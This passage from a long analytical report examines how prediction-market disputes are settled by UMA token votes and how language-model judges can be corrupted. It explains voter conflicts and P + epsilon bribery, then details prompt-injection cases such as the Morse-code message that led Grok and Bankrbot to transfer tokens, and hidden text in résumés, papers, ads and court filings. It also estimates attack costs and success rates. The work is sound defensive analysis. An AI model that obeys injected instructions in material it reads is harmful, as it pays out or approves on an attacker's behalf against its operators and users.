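UMA's votes are on a public blockchain, so journalists could compare them with Polymarket trades. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, though having an account isn't in itself a conflict of interest. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome, according to Finance Magnates.

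Devor, writing in Barron's, found conflicts far more often. In a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period, 36 included voters with live bets on the market. All of those voters backed the side they had bet on.

Chance can't explain the gap between the two estimates. A random sample in which 36 of 50 disputes had a conflict suggests a true share of roughly 58% to 83%, well above one in five. The investigations covered different periods and may have used different rules for matching wallets or counting small bets. Both can miss a voter who bets from an unconnected wallet. Both also count disputes with at least one conflicted voter, rather than the fraction of voters who had a conflict.

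The perfect match between bets and votes is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is No will both bet on No and vote No. Lambur told Devor that the conflicted votes were too few to change any result. Even if that is right, a conflicted voter can still affect a result by persuading others.

Bloomberg's analysis found that nine wallets had cast about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, and had almost always voted together and won. Cross quotes the analysis in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Gensyn wrongly credits this finding to the Wall Street Journal, which had separately calculated the ten largest wallets' share in each dispute.

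A bloc with half the votes will usually win whether or not it is right, so its record is weak evidence of good judgement. Voting together does not prove collusion either, because many disputes are about proposals that someone made too early, and honest voters should agree on those.

UMA's penalties may encourage concentration. Each voting round usually includes at least four disputes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Solo Voting vs. Voting Pools*. With a round every 48 hours, someone who missed every vote for a year would lose about half their stake before counting rewards. UMA set the penalty so that such a person would break even, but it based the calculation on the much lower number of votes in earlier years.

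Small holders can avoid the work by lending their votes to a pool. One pool, UMA.rocks, advertised a return of about 21% a year. The professional trader known as Domer calls it the largest and most influential voter and says its decision-makers bet on the markets they judge. In May 2026 the pool removed a prominent member, "Scout", over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them, and argued that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

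Scout has a point about expertise, since people who follow an obscure question closely are often the ones who bet on it. But a knowledgeable trader can submit evidence without having a vote. Lambur told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets "are generally treated with suspicion", but that doesn't reduce the number of votes they can cast.

### What has changed since May 2026

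The number of disputed markets has grown faster than the reforms. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, citing Bloomberg, reports that UMA votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. Polymarket points out that only 0.21% of its markets went to a vote over the preceding year. But those markets include some of the biggest.

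Polymarket and Risk Labs, the team behind UMA, confirmed plans in 2025 to improve or replace the process. Their partner Eigen Labs later told Bloomberg that the project was "on pause". *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Polymarket was testing new contracts that can connect each market to UMA, Chainlink or another oracle. The article was machine-written and had no human review. The new contracts would make UMA easier to replace, but wouldn't by themselves change who votes in markets that still use it.

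In late November 2026, UMA's FAQs still gave the same 0.1% penalty, 65% threshold and one-week lock-up. They contained no rule against voting on a market in which the voter has a position. UMA would struggle to enforce one, because a voter can bet from a second wallet. A company that appoints a panel of named people to review refunds or grants could enforce such a rule more easily, since it can ask them to declare their interests and remove those who lie.

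### Voting for the likely winner

Even a voter with no bets has a reason to vote for an answer they think is false if they expect it to win, because UMA treats the winning answer as correct and penalises everyone who voted for a different one. UMA's designers rely on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If voters all read the same news and can't coordinate, the truth is often the easiest answer to agree on.

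Suppose a voter with 100,000 staked tokens is certain that the answer is Yes but thinks No has an 80% chance of winning. Voting Yes carries an 80% chance of losing 100 tokens and voting No carries a 20% chance, so the voter does better by voting No, however strong the evidence for Yes. If enough people reason this way, their expectation that No will win makes it win.

Secret ballots are meant to stop voters from copying each other, but voters can still announce their choices. In March 2026 Polymarket ran a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump said he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March someone with about 10% of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and with no fresh news the market's odds of Yes climbed as high as 96.5%. Then Polymarket declared that there was no consensus among credible reports.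 Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as No.

Voters can also use market prices as a signal. UMA tells its voters not to follow the odds, but recommends extra research before voting against strong odds. This makes sense when the odds reflect what traders know about the event, but if traders are betting on how the vote will go, voters who consult the odds may only be seeing a forecast of their own votes. A manipulator could also buy shares in the false answer to make it look like the favourite.

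A dispute in June 2026 showed how much influence Polymarket itself has. Traders had bet on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that holds large amounts of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, and the price of Yes rose to 81 cents. Polymarket then added a clarification that confirmation of the sale also had to come before the deadline, and the price fell to almost nothing.

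In the final vote, 98.6% of voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Polymarket instructs voters to consider its clarifications, and each voter could expect the others to follow this one, so the near-unanimous result doesn't show that voters thought No was the natural reading of the original rule. Two traders sued Polymarket on 3 July, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

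### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described how a briber could exploit voters who earn money by agreeing with the majority. He called this the P + epsilon attack, where P is the normal reward for a winning vote and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether a claim is true, and everyone in the majority earns $10. The claim is true, but a briber wants the answer False. The briber promises $11 to anyone who votes False, payable only if False loses. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

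| Choice | Most others vote True | Most others vote False |
|---|---|---|
| Vote True | $10 | $0 |
| Vote False without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Vote False with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the promise in place, voting False pays more whatever the others do. If everyone votes False for this reason, False wins, the voters collect their ordinary $10 and the briber pays nothing. The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable, because a narrow failure, with 49 people voting False, would cost $539. A program on a blockchain could hold that sum and pay it automatically.

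UMA analyses a more expensive version, in which the briber pays for every corrupt vote whether or not the attack succeeds. It assumes honest voters share a fixed pool of rewards, so each earns twice as much if only half the voters are honest. With a pool of $1,000 for 100 voters, the briber would have to offer more than $20 to each of 51 people, just over $1,000 in total. To counter this, UMA says token holders could vote to raise the reward whenever someone offered a bribe.

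This reply is weaker against Buterin's version, because the briber can also raise the promised bribe and still pay nothing if the attack succeeds. Token holders would also have to approve the higher reward before the disputed vote ended, which might leave them only a few days.

Offsetting UMA's current penalties would take little money. In the earlier example of 20 million staked tokens, if the truth wins with exactly 65% of the vote, voters with 7 million tokens are on the losing side. Together they would forfeit 7,000 tokens and miss about 3,800 more that they would have earned by voting for the winner. At 51 cents per token, a promise of slightly more than $5,500 would cover both.

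That sum leaves out any fall in the token's price. A small holder may ignore the fall, because one small vote is unlikely to change the result that causes it. A holder with 20% of the votes has more reason to refuse the bribe, since those votes could decide the outcome and the holder would bear much of the loss. Concentrated voting therefore makes this kind of bribe less attractive, although it also gives an attacker fewer people to persuade.

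UMA's votes are secret only until voters reveal their answers. A briber can wait until then, check the same public records that journalists used to compare votes with bets, and pay the wallets that voted as agreed. This weakens another argument from UMA's supporters, described in Stocktwits' *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity*, that a briber can't verify who has earned a bribe because votes are secret.

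Voters could also use the promise to take money from the briber. If 60 of the 100 vote True and 40 vote False, True wins and the briber owes $440. But everyone would rather be among the 40, who earn a dollar more. Voters would have to choose the 40 at random or share the proceeds, and anonymous strangers have no easy way to enforce either arrangement.

Kleros, a crypto arbitration service that draws jurors at random from people who stake its token, relies mainly on its appeals process to resist bribery. Each appeal brings in a larger jury, and the final ruling determines which jurors from the earlier rounds lose their deposits. A briber who wins the first round must then be ready to make the same promise to more people in the next. Jurors who expect an honest final ruling also have less reason to believe that taking the bribe will put them on the winning side.

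Appeals make the attack harder, but the last jury faces the same payoffs as the first. If people expect the briber to win the last round, jurors in earlier rounds may vote the briber's way too. Augur, an older prediction market, therefore allows a fork as a last resort, in which its token splits into rival versions that accept different answers. Holders have to choose a version, and those who choose the false one may end up with tokens that nobody wants. A fork disrupts every market on Augur, so it is a credible threat only for disputes important enough to make users take sides.

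## How have language models been manipulated into approving or paying?

Anyone who writes text that a language model judges can try to influence its ruling. For example, a customer who wants a refund writes the complaint that the model reads, and an advertiser writes the advertisement that it reviews. Either can lie in that text, as they could to a human reader, or include instructions to the model.

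Researchers and journalists have documented many attempts to manipulate language models into approving or paying, but few confirmed payments. The clearest loss outside of contests is the theft of about $150,000 to $200,000 from a crypto wallet linked to the chatbot Grok. In contests such as Freysa, people paid for the chance to talk a model into releasing a prize.

### Why a model can mistake evidence for an order

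Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refunds and instructs it to pay up to $200 when an item arrives broken. When a customer complains, the shop's software adds the complaint to these instructions and sends the model the combined text. The model processes this text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. If part of the complaint looks like an instruction from the shop, the model may follow it.

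Developers can put markers around the customer's part of the input and train the model to give the shop's part priority. This makes attacks harder, but the model has only learned a tendency from examples, and no separate program enforces that priority.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. Websites used to paste visitors' input into the commands they sent to a database, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no such separation, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

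Even a model that never followed a customer's instructions could accept the customer's false evidence as true. Many job applicants and insurance fraudsters submit false evidence instead of giving the model instructions.

### Morse code and the Grok wallet

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. Bankrbot, an AI agent made by the crypto company Bankr, trades and transfers tokens when users ask it to in plain English. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with Bankrbot, including Grok's. Whoever controls the account controls the wallet, so Bankrbot could treat a post by Grok as a request from the wallet's owner.

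On 4 May 2026, someone used this arrangement to take 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB. The attacker deleted the original message, but CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from other posts. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr club membership token, which reportedly gave the wallet wider permission to transfer funds. They then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot with an instruction to send the tokens, and Bankrbot sent them.

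Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000, the figure given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. The attacker's only known expense was the membership token. The theft was easy to discover because Bankrbot announced the transfer and a public blockchain recorded it.

A Bankr developer known as 0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* valued the funds at $174,000, which would leave about $35,000 unreturned. A group called the DRB Task Force said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the token's community obtained the attacker's personal details. An attacker who had stayed anonymous might have kept everything.

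Grok and Bankrbot each worked roughly as designed. Grok translated the coded message on request, and Bankrbot, which had the authority to pay, followed a clear instruction from the account that controlled the wallet. The weakness was that Bankrbot treated Grok's posts as payment orders, even though any stranger could influence what Grok posted. A more cautious Grok might have refused this message, but the attacker could have tried again with a different code.

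Bankr responded by blocking Grok's account, which protects the wallet even if someone tricks Grok. In August 2026, researchers could still trick Grok into handing over users' chats by giving it encrypted instructions. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that the attack still worked two months after xAI learned of it.

### The block that Bankr lost

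Bankr had already stopped its bot, Bankrbot, from responding to Grok once. In March 2025, people on X asked Grok to suggest names for new cryptocurrencies, and Bankrbot took the replies as requests and created the tokens. Bankr explained that it blocked Grok because Grok wasn't designed to manage a wallet or protect its funds, ForkLog reported.

Reports from the time of this earlier episode describe unwanted tokens, not stolen money, although some accounts call it another loss. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an entry in its register of AI incidents, found no reported harm.

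According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to stop one model from passing injected instructions to another, but the developers left this block out when they rewrote the bot. The omission made the wallet easy to rob, even if neither model had become easier to fool. A security test of an AI judge can therefore go out of date when the software around the judge changes.

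### Traps for agents and an advertisement for its reviewer

Grok's attacker targeted a particular wallet, but other attackers leave instructions on web pages for any agent that reads them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two searches for such pages. The security company Forcepoint found one page containing the full details of a PayPal payment and step-by-step directions for an agent able to make payments. Another was meant to steer agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe.

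Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The pages show that people are trying to steal from agents, but not that any agent has paid.

Scammers have also written hidden text for models that review advertisements. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The scammer hid text in the page's code, presented it as new instructions from the reviewing system's operator, and claimed that a compliance team had already checked the ad. If the ad was approved, the scammer stood to reach shoppers and take their money. Unit 42 doesn't estimate what the attack cost, but adding hidden text to an existing page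 costs almost nothing.

Unit 42 found the page through its monitoring of the web, reported it in December 2025 and published the full analysis on 3 March 2026. The evidence shows only an attempt, although a heading in the analysis calls the case a "bypass". Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad checker in actual use. The ad may still have got through somewhere. To find out, an advertising platform would have to check whether its own model read and approved the page.

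### Hidden text in résumés

For job applicants, the resource at stake is an interview. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés that the recruitment software company hireEZ had collected over several years. They looked for text that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page or one-point type.

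One of their detectors first checks each piece of text for tiny type, faint colours and other signs that it may be hidden. It then passes anything suspicious to a language model to determine whether the text was hidden deliberately, since an ordinary formatting error can also make text invisible. Another detector gives a model both a picture of the page and the text that software extracts from it, to find anything that appears only in the extracted text.

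The researchers flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of one dataset and 0.91% of the other. They estimated that 86.1% of the flagged résumés contained an injection, which would be about 1,750. The true number could be higher because the detectors miss some. The share of résumés with hidden text peaked in 2024, but the number kept growing as more people applied.

In more than 90% of the hidden passages, applicants had added lists of skills or invented experience rather than instructions. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of defences, suggests why this can work better than giving orders. Many screening systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and past jobs before scoring it. An order to rank the applicant first doesn't belong in any field, so it may never reach the scoring model, but a false qualification fits under "skills".

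A recruiter can defeat both tricks by giving the model an image of the page instead of the extracted text, so that its input is roughly what a person would see. But this doesn't stop an applicant from writing the same false qualification in normal black type.

None of this shows how many applicants got an interview they would otherwise have missed. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment with made-up résumés, hidden text helped most when few applicants used it. Each résumé gained less as more included it, and the advantage disappeared when most or all did.

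That natural limit exists because applicants compete for places in a ranking. Customers asking for refunds don't compete with each other, so a message that works for one can keep working for others.

### Research papers and court filings

Researchers have used the same trick to get better reviews of their papers. Journals and conferences ask experts to judge papers before accepting them, and some of those experts paste the papers into a chatbot instead of reading them. Search Engine Journal recounts that in July 2025 Nikkei Asia found hidden text in papers by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. Zhicheng Lin, who analysed the episode, identified 18 such papers. Some of the hidden text demanded a positive review, and some gave detailed marking criteria that would favour the paper.

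Some of the researchers said they had planted the text to catch reviewers who secretly used AI. Lin rejected this explanation because someone setting a trap would tell the model to refuse the review, whereas these researchers told it to praise the paper. Nobody has shown that the text got any of the papers accepted, but it could plausibly have helped. When Federico Torrielli and colleagues tested similar text on ChatGPT and Gemini, it produced favourable reviews more than 98% of the time.

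In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut without a lawyer, asked the court to rule in his favour by default. His filings contained tiny white text telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) report that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the documents on paper. They describe his ruling of 6 August as apparently the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

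Elliott said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Spader didn't believe him, and called it "stunning" that he had kept hiding messages after learning that he faced a hearing about them. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge as explaining that the court uses AI to check legal authorities but not to review filings. The attempt therefore couldn't have worked, but Spader still punished it by withdrawing Elliott's permission to file electronically. This also makes it harder for him to hide messages, because white text doesn't show up on printed filings.

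A Brazilian labour court that did use AI to review filings had already dealt with a similar case. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), two lawyers hid white text in a petition telling the court's AI not to challenge it, and the court fined them. JetStream reports that the court's AI tool had caught and blocked the text. Software can check every filing for hidden text, whereas Spader found it by reading on paper and wondering about a gap.

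### Photographs of damage that never happened

A fake photograph can deceive a model without containing any instruction. Insurers, sellers and police have described several AI-generated fakes, but in most of these cases people handled or investigated the claims. The cases show what an AI judge is likely to receive, but not how often it would be fooled.

One of the largest sums was £80,000, in a claim described by Allianz UK (2026). The customer said a leak had flooded a kitchen and sent a photograph of the floor under water. Investigators found that the kitchen had never flooded. The repair invoices were fake, and in the photograph the ripples looked inconsistent and the reflections didn't match the cabinets. In a smaller case, fraudsters took a picture of a van from its owner's business page, used AI to add a crack to the bumper and sent it with a false repair invoice for about £1,000. Allianz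 exposed them by finding the original picture.

The insurers' totals are much larger, but they don't measure fraud with AI images. Aviva (2026) detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. That figure covers every kind of suspected claims fraud and, for the first time, includes Direct Line, an insurer Aviva bought that year. Aviva says AI-made images are becoming more common but doesn't say how many it found. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims, up 71% in a year. AutoTrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* reports that Admiral links the rise to people exaggerating their claims. Either total could also rise because the insurer has become better at finding fraud.

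Refund claims involve smaller sums. In November 2025 a customer in southern China bought eight live crabs, told the seller that six had arrived dead and sent photos and videos of them. The seller refunded 195 yuan, or $27 (Li, 2025, *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim*), but later noticed that the photos and videos showed different numbers of male and female crabs. Police established that the customer had faked the evidence with AI, detained the customer for eight days and recovered the money (Li, 2025; China Daily, 2025). Other Chinese sellers complained that month of fake pictures showing mouldy fruit and a rusty electric toothbrush, according to Lu in the South China Morning Post.

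In March 2026, police in Cicero, New York, arrested a man who said that ice falling from a patrol car had damaged his car. His photograph carried a watermark from Meta's AI tool. Officers found no damage to his car, and camera footage showed no build-up of ice on the patrol car, according to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026). He admitted the claim was false.

The footage would have exposed the claim even without the watermark. A forger can remove a watermark or generate a more convincing reflection, but can't easily change a recording that somebody else holds. A refund system could likewise compare a customer's photo with one that the seller took when packing the item.

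### Why small frauds rarely come to light

As with corrupted data, the known cases probably leave out many successes. Most of the forgers made a visible mistake, such as leaving a watermark or reusing a public photograph. A false claim without such a mistake looks like any other in the insurer's files. Successful hidden text is just as hard to notice afterwards, because it produces an ordinary approval. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by searching a whole collection of résumés instead of waiting for complaints, but they could count only attempts.

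Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) reports a survey in which one in three consumers said they would consider digitally altering an image or document to strengthen an insurance claim. Verisk sells fraud-detection services to insurers, and many people who would consider this may never do it. Still, an automated system that handles a million claims a year could lose a lot of money if even a small fraction of them tried.

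Investigating a small claim can cost far more than paying it. City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* describes a Chinese seller who suspected that a buyer's photos of a mouldy durian were fake. He twice made a 1,600-kilometre round trip to the buyer's city, searched rubbish bins for the packaging and spent over 5,000 yuan, about 25 times the disputed amount. Police confirmed that the buyer had faked the photos, though not necessarily with AI. Most sellers would have accepted the loss, and the fraud would not have become public.

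Rejecting every suspicious picture would be cheaper but would hurt honest customers. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* that an investigator at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark is worried that people are already dismissing genuine footage as AI-generated. An AI judge that became stricter about photographs could make the same mistake, and a customer whose kitchen really had flooded would then need another way to prove it.

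## What does it cost to corrupt a language-model judge?

Most known attacks on language models were cheap, but that record leaves out failed attempts, which attackers also pay for. The cost of getting a false ruling depends on how often an attempt works and whether the attacker can first practise somewhere cheap.

### A judge that can't take a bribe

In January 2026, Andrew Hall proposed in an article for a16z crypto that prediction markets use language models as judges. Before trading opens, a market's creator would choose a dated version of a model, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult, and record these choices on a blockchain. Traders could inspect them before deciding whether to trade. After the event, the recorded model would run with the recorded prompt, and its answer would decide who gets the money.

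One of Hall's examples is a $6 million market on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, but the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and traders disagreed about which account should decide the market. With a fixed judge, a trader could have described that situation to the model beforehand and seen how it ruled.

As Hall writes, the model "can't be bribed," but it also has no stake to lose. An attacker therefore avoids a briber's main expense, which is compensating voters for what they risk, and pays only to find an input that produces the false answer.

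The openness that helps honest traders also makes it easier for an attacker to search for text that changes the judge's decision. The attacker can copy the judge, give it the evidence it will probably see, add different text and watch what it decides. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can do this unseen on their own computers. A company that hosts a closed model might notice thousands of similar requests and ban the account, but a few dozen would look much like a trader checking how the judge reads the rules.

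Committing to one judge model also means that if someone publishes a working attack while a market is open, the platform can't switch to a better model without breaking its promise to traders. Hall expects people to keep deciding when to update the default models and what to do about obviously wrong answers. Giving people the power to overrule the model could rescue a market threatened by a known attack, but it would also give attackers a reason to bribe them.

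### The cost of searching

Suppose each trial costs c and has a probability p of producing the false ruling. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p trials on average, so the expected cost of the search is

c/p

If each trial costs 5 cents and one in 100,000 works, a successful attack costs $5,000 on average. *TRACE* (2026), a study of multi-message attacks on chatbots, uses the same kind of ratio of cost to success rate to compare defences.

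Five cents is a realistic price for a trial on one of the best models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the model reads 5,000 tokens and writes 250, the input costs 4 cents and the output 1 cent. Attacking a cheaper judge costs less. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that UMA's language model agent works out an outcome for about half a cent, and at that price the same search would cost $500.

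The attacker's time also counts toward c. Someone who values an hour at $60 and spends five minutes writing each attempt adds $5 per attempt, a hundred times the computing cost. A program that writes and tests attacks avoids most of that expense.

If each trial has a one in 100,000 chance of working, an attacker who makes 100,000 trials has a 63% chance of finding an attack that works. A 95% chance would cost about $15,000.

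This formula doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. A platform can demand a larger bond in a larger market, but a fixed model processes the same text in the same way whether $1,000 or $10 million depends on its decision. The $5,000 would be a negligible expense for an attacker who could gain $495,000, as in the earlier example of the cheap No shares.

The cost of a reusable attack has to be compared with the total an attacker can gain from it before someone stops it. If it costs $5,000 to find a text that fools the judge, and the attacker can use that text to gain $1,000 in each of 200 small markets, the attack brings in $200,000. Hall's commitment can increase that total, because every open market that has recorded the vulnerable model must keep using it.

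Testing can't establish that p is zero. If n independent trials all fail, the usual 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. A platform that spends $5,000 on 100,000 failed trials can therefore be confident only that p is below 3 in 100,000, so an attacker's expected cost could be as low as $1,700, about a third of what the platform spent on testing. This limit applies only to attacks similar to those tested.

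The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, also thinks that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but adds that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases."

### Should the judge be secret?

If a platform hid the model and prompt, an attacker would have to guess them or practise on the live system. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, includes some tests that let attackers tune their text against the exact target and try hundreds of times. Real attackers usually can't do this, according to the report, because they don't know how the target is set up and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Attackers face neither obstacle when the judge's model and prompt are public and fixed.

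But secrecy would leave traders betting on rules they can't read. A prompt could settle what counts as a "suit" or a "permanent" peace. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research on language-model judges, also reports that the choice of prompt template alone can change a judge's resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points.

Even if a judge's prompt is kept secret, the person who wrote it still knows it. On Delphi, the market's creator writes the prompt and also holds a position in the market. If Delphi hid its prompts, the creator would be the only trader able to practise manipulating the judge.

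The platform could publish a hash of the prompt before trading and reveal the prompt afterwards, much as UMA's voters do with their answers. Traders would then know that nobody had changed the prompt, but not whether it was fair. Or the platform could publish the prompt and a list of models, and pick one model at random after the evidence had been submitted. An attacker would then need text that worked on most of the listed models.

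How much protection it would give to pick the judge at random from a list of models depends on how well attacks transfer between them, and the evidence is mixed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tried 2,679 successful attacks from a public contest on every model in it. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A random choice therefore protects little against someone who can beat the strongest model on the list.

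Attacks transferred much less in a contest to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money to forbidden recipients. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 2,809 of the players' attempts on 14 models. Only 73 worked on any model, and only one of those worked on five. The totals differ mostly because Dziemian and colleagues started with attacks that had already worked, whereas Uchibeke included the failures. But even Uchibeke's successful attacks rarely worked on several models, so an attack on a payment agent may depend more on the particular model than the other contest suggests.

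### What Freysa's players paid

In the Freysa contest, players paid for each message they sent to an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency prize and had instructions never to release it. In November 2024 one player got it to pay out $47,316, after 195 people had sent 482 messages, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024).

The first message cost $10, and the fee rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a limit of $4,500. The prize started at $3,000, and the organisers added 70% of the fees to it, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*. By the end, a message cost $444.36, according to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent*.

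Adding up 482 fees on this schedule gives

$10 × (1.0078⁴⁸² − 1) / 0.0078 ≈ $53,000

Working backwards from the final prize gives a higher total, ($47,316 − $3,000) / 0.7, or about $63,000. Players paid in the cryptocurrency ether, so changes in its dollar price may explain part of the gap. According to the chatbot's answer to a question about the fees in The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 15% went back to players. If that is correct, players spent between $45,000 and $54,000 after refunds, about as much as the prize.

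On these totals, the players as a group roughly broke even, but the winner didn't have to pay for the others' failed attempts. A $444 message that could win $47,000 was worth sending if it had even a 1% chance of success. The fees from failed attempts also increased the prize. A platform that charges for attempts in order to discourage them shouldn't add the money to what an attacker can win.

The winner convinced the agent, Freysa, that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, and then offered to donate $100. Willison points out that Freysa's prompt and source code were public. A player could have built a rough copy and tried this trick on it before paying for a real message. The copy would have been rough because, according to SourcePulse's summary, the published material didn't identify the exact model. At 5 cents each, 482 practice messages would have cost about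 $24.

Fees therefore deter people who have to practise on the live system, but not people who can practise on a copy, which Hall's proposal makes easy. Fees would also be hard to use outside a game, since a shop can't charge a customer $444 to make a complaint.

### How often attacks succeed

Judge models have done badly in most published tests. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found several kinds of attack that often worked across different tasks and models. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks that adapted to the judge succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. The five models tested included a very small one, Llama 3.2 3B, so the best current models may well do better. Alibaba's PAI-Judge, a commercial product, resisted ordinary attacks, but a combined attack raised its average scores from about 1.5 to over 6, according to *Security in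 LLM-as-a-Judge*.

Most tests of the newest models use a different attack, in which someone hides text in a web page or file to make an AI agent do something harmful. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, Schneier and Anthropic. The tests differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within several attempts |
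|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |

OpenAI's own tests found a similar figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% per attempt, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

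Even the lowest of these success rates is far above one in 100,000. At 5 cents a trial, the expected cost per successful attack is $50 at a 0.1% success rate and less than $2 at 3.1%. These figures leave out the work of inventing the attacks, because the tests reuse ones that had already succeeded elsewhere. But a judge may be easier to corrupt than an agent, because "No" is an answer it is supposed to give some of the time, while an action like deleting someone's files looks harmful.

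If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. The judge must therefore be much harder to corrupt on some tasks than on others. This gives little protection to a platform with many markets, because an attacker can pick the easy ones, where the cost is lower than the average success rate implies.

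An attacker that learns does much better than one that uses a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against a program trained on the same 40 coding tasks used in the test, with 200 attempts at each task. The attacks succeeded in 57% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the tasks. Extra safeguards cut the rate to 13%, but attacks still succeeded at least once in 36 tasks. When a similar program attacked the model as it operated a computer through its screen, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

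A fixed judge may also get cheaper to corrupt as attackers improve. In July 2026, attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, they did so 4.8% of the time on an updated test with new attacks and tasks. The test changed in other ways too, so not all of the increase is due to better attacks. Still, attacks would keep improving during the life of a market that stays open for a year.

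Some published attack success rates are probably too high, because researchers often use another model to decide whether an attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for that model's errors considerably lowered the success rates of several methods. Uchibeke avoided the problem by checking whether the simulated bank had sent money to a forbidden recipient. With no safeguard besides the model, it did so in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about one in 550. Two of the 790 player sessions produced half of these transfers, so an average across many amateurs may greatly overstate the cost to a skilled attacker.

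### What laboratories pay for attacks

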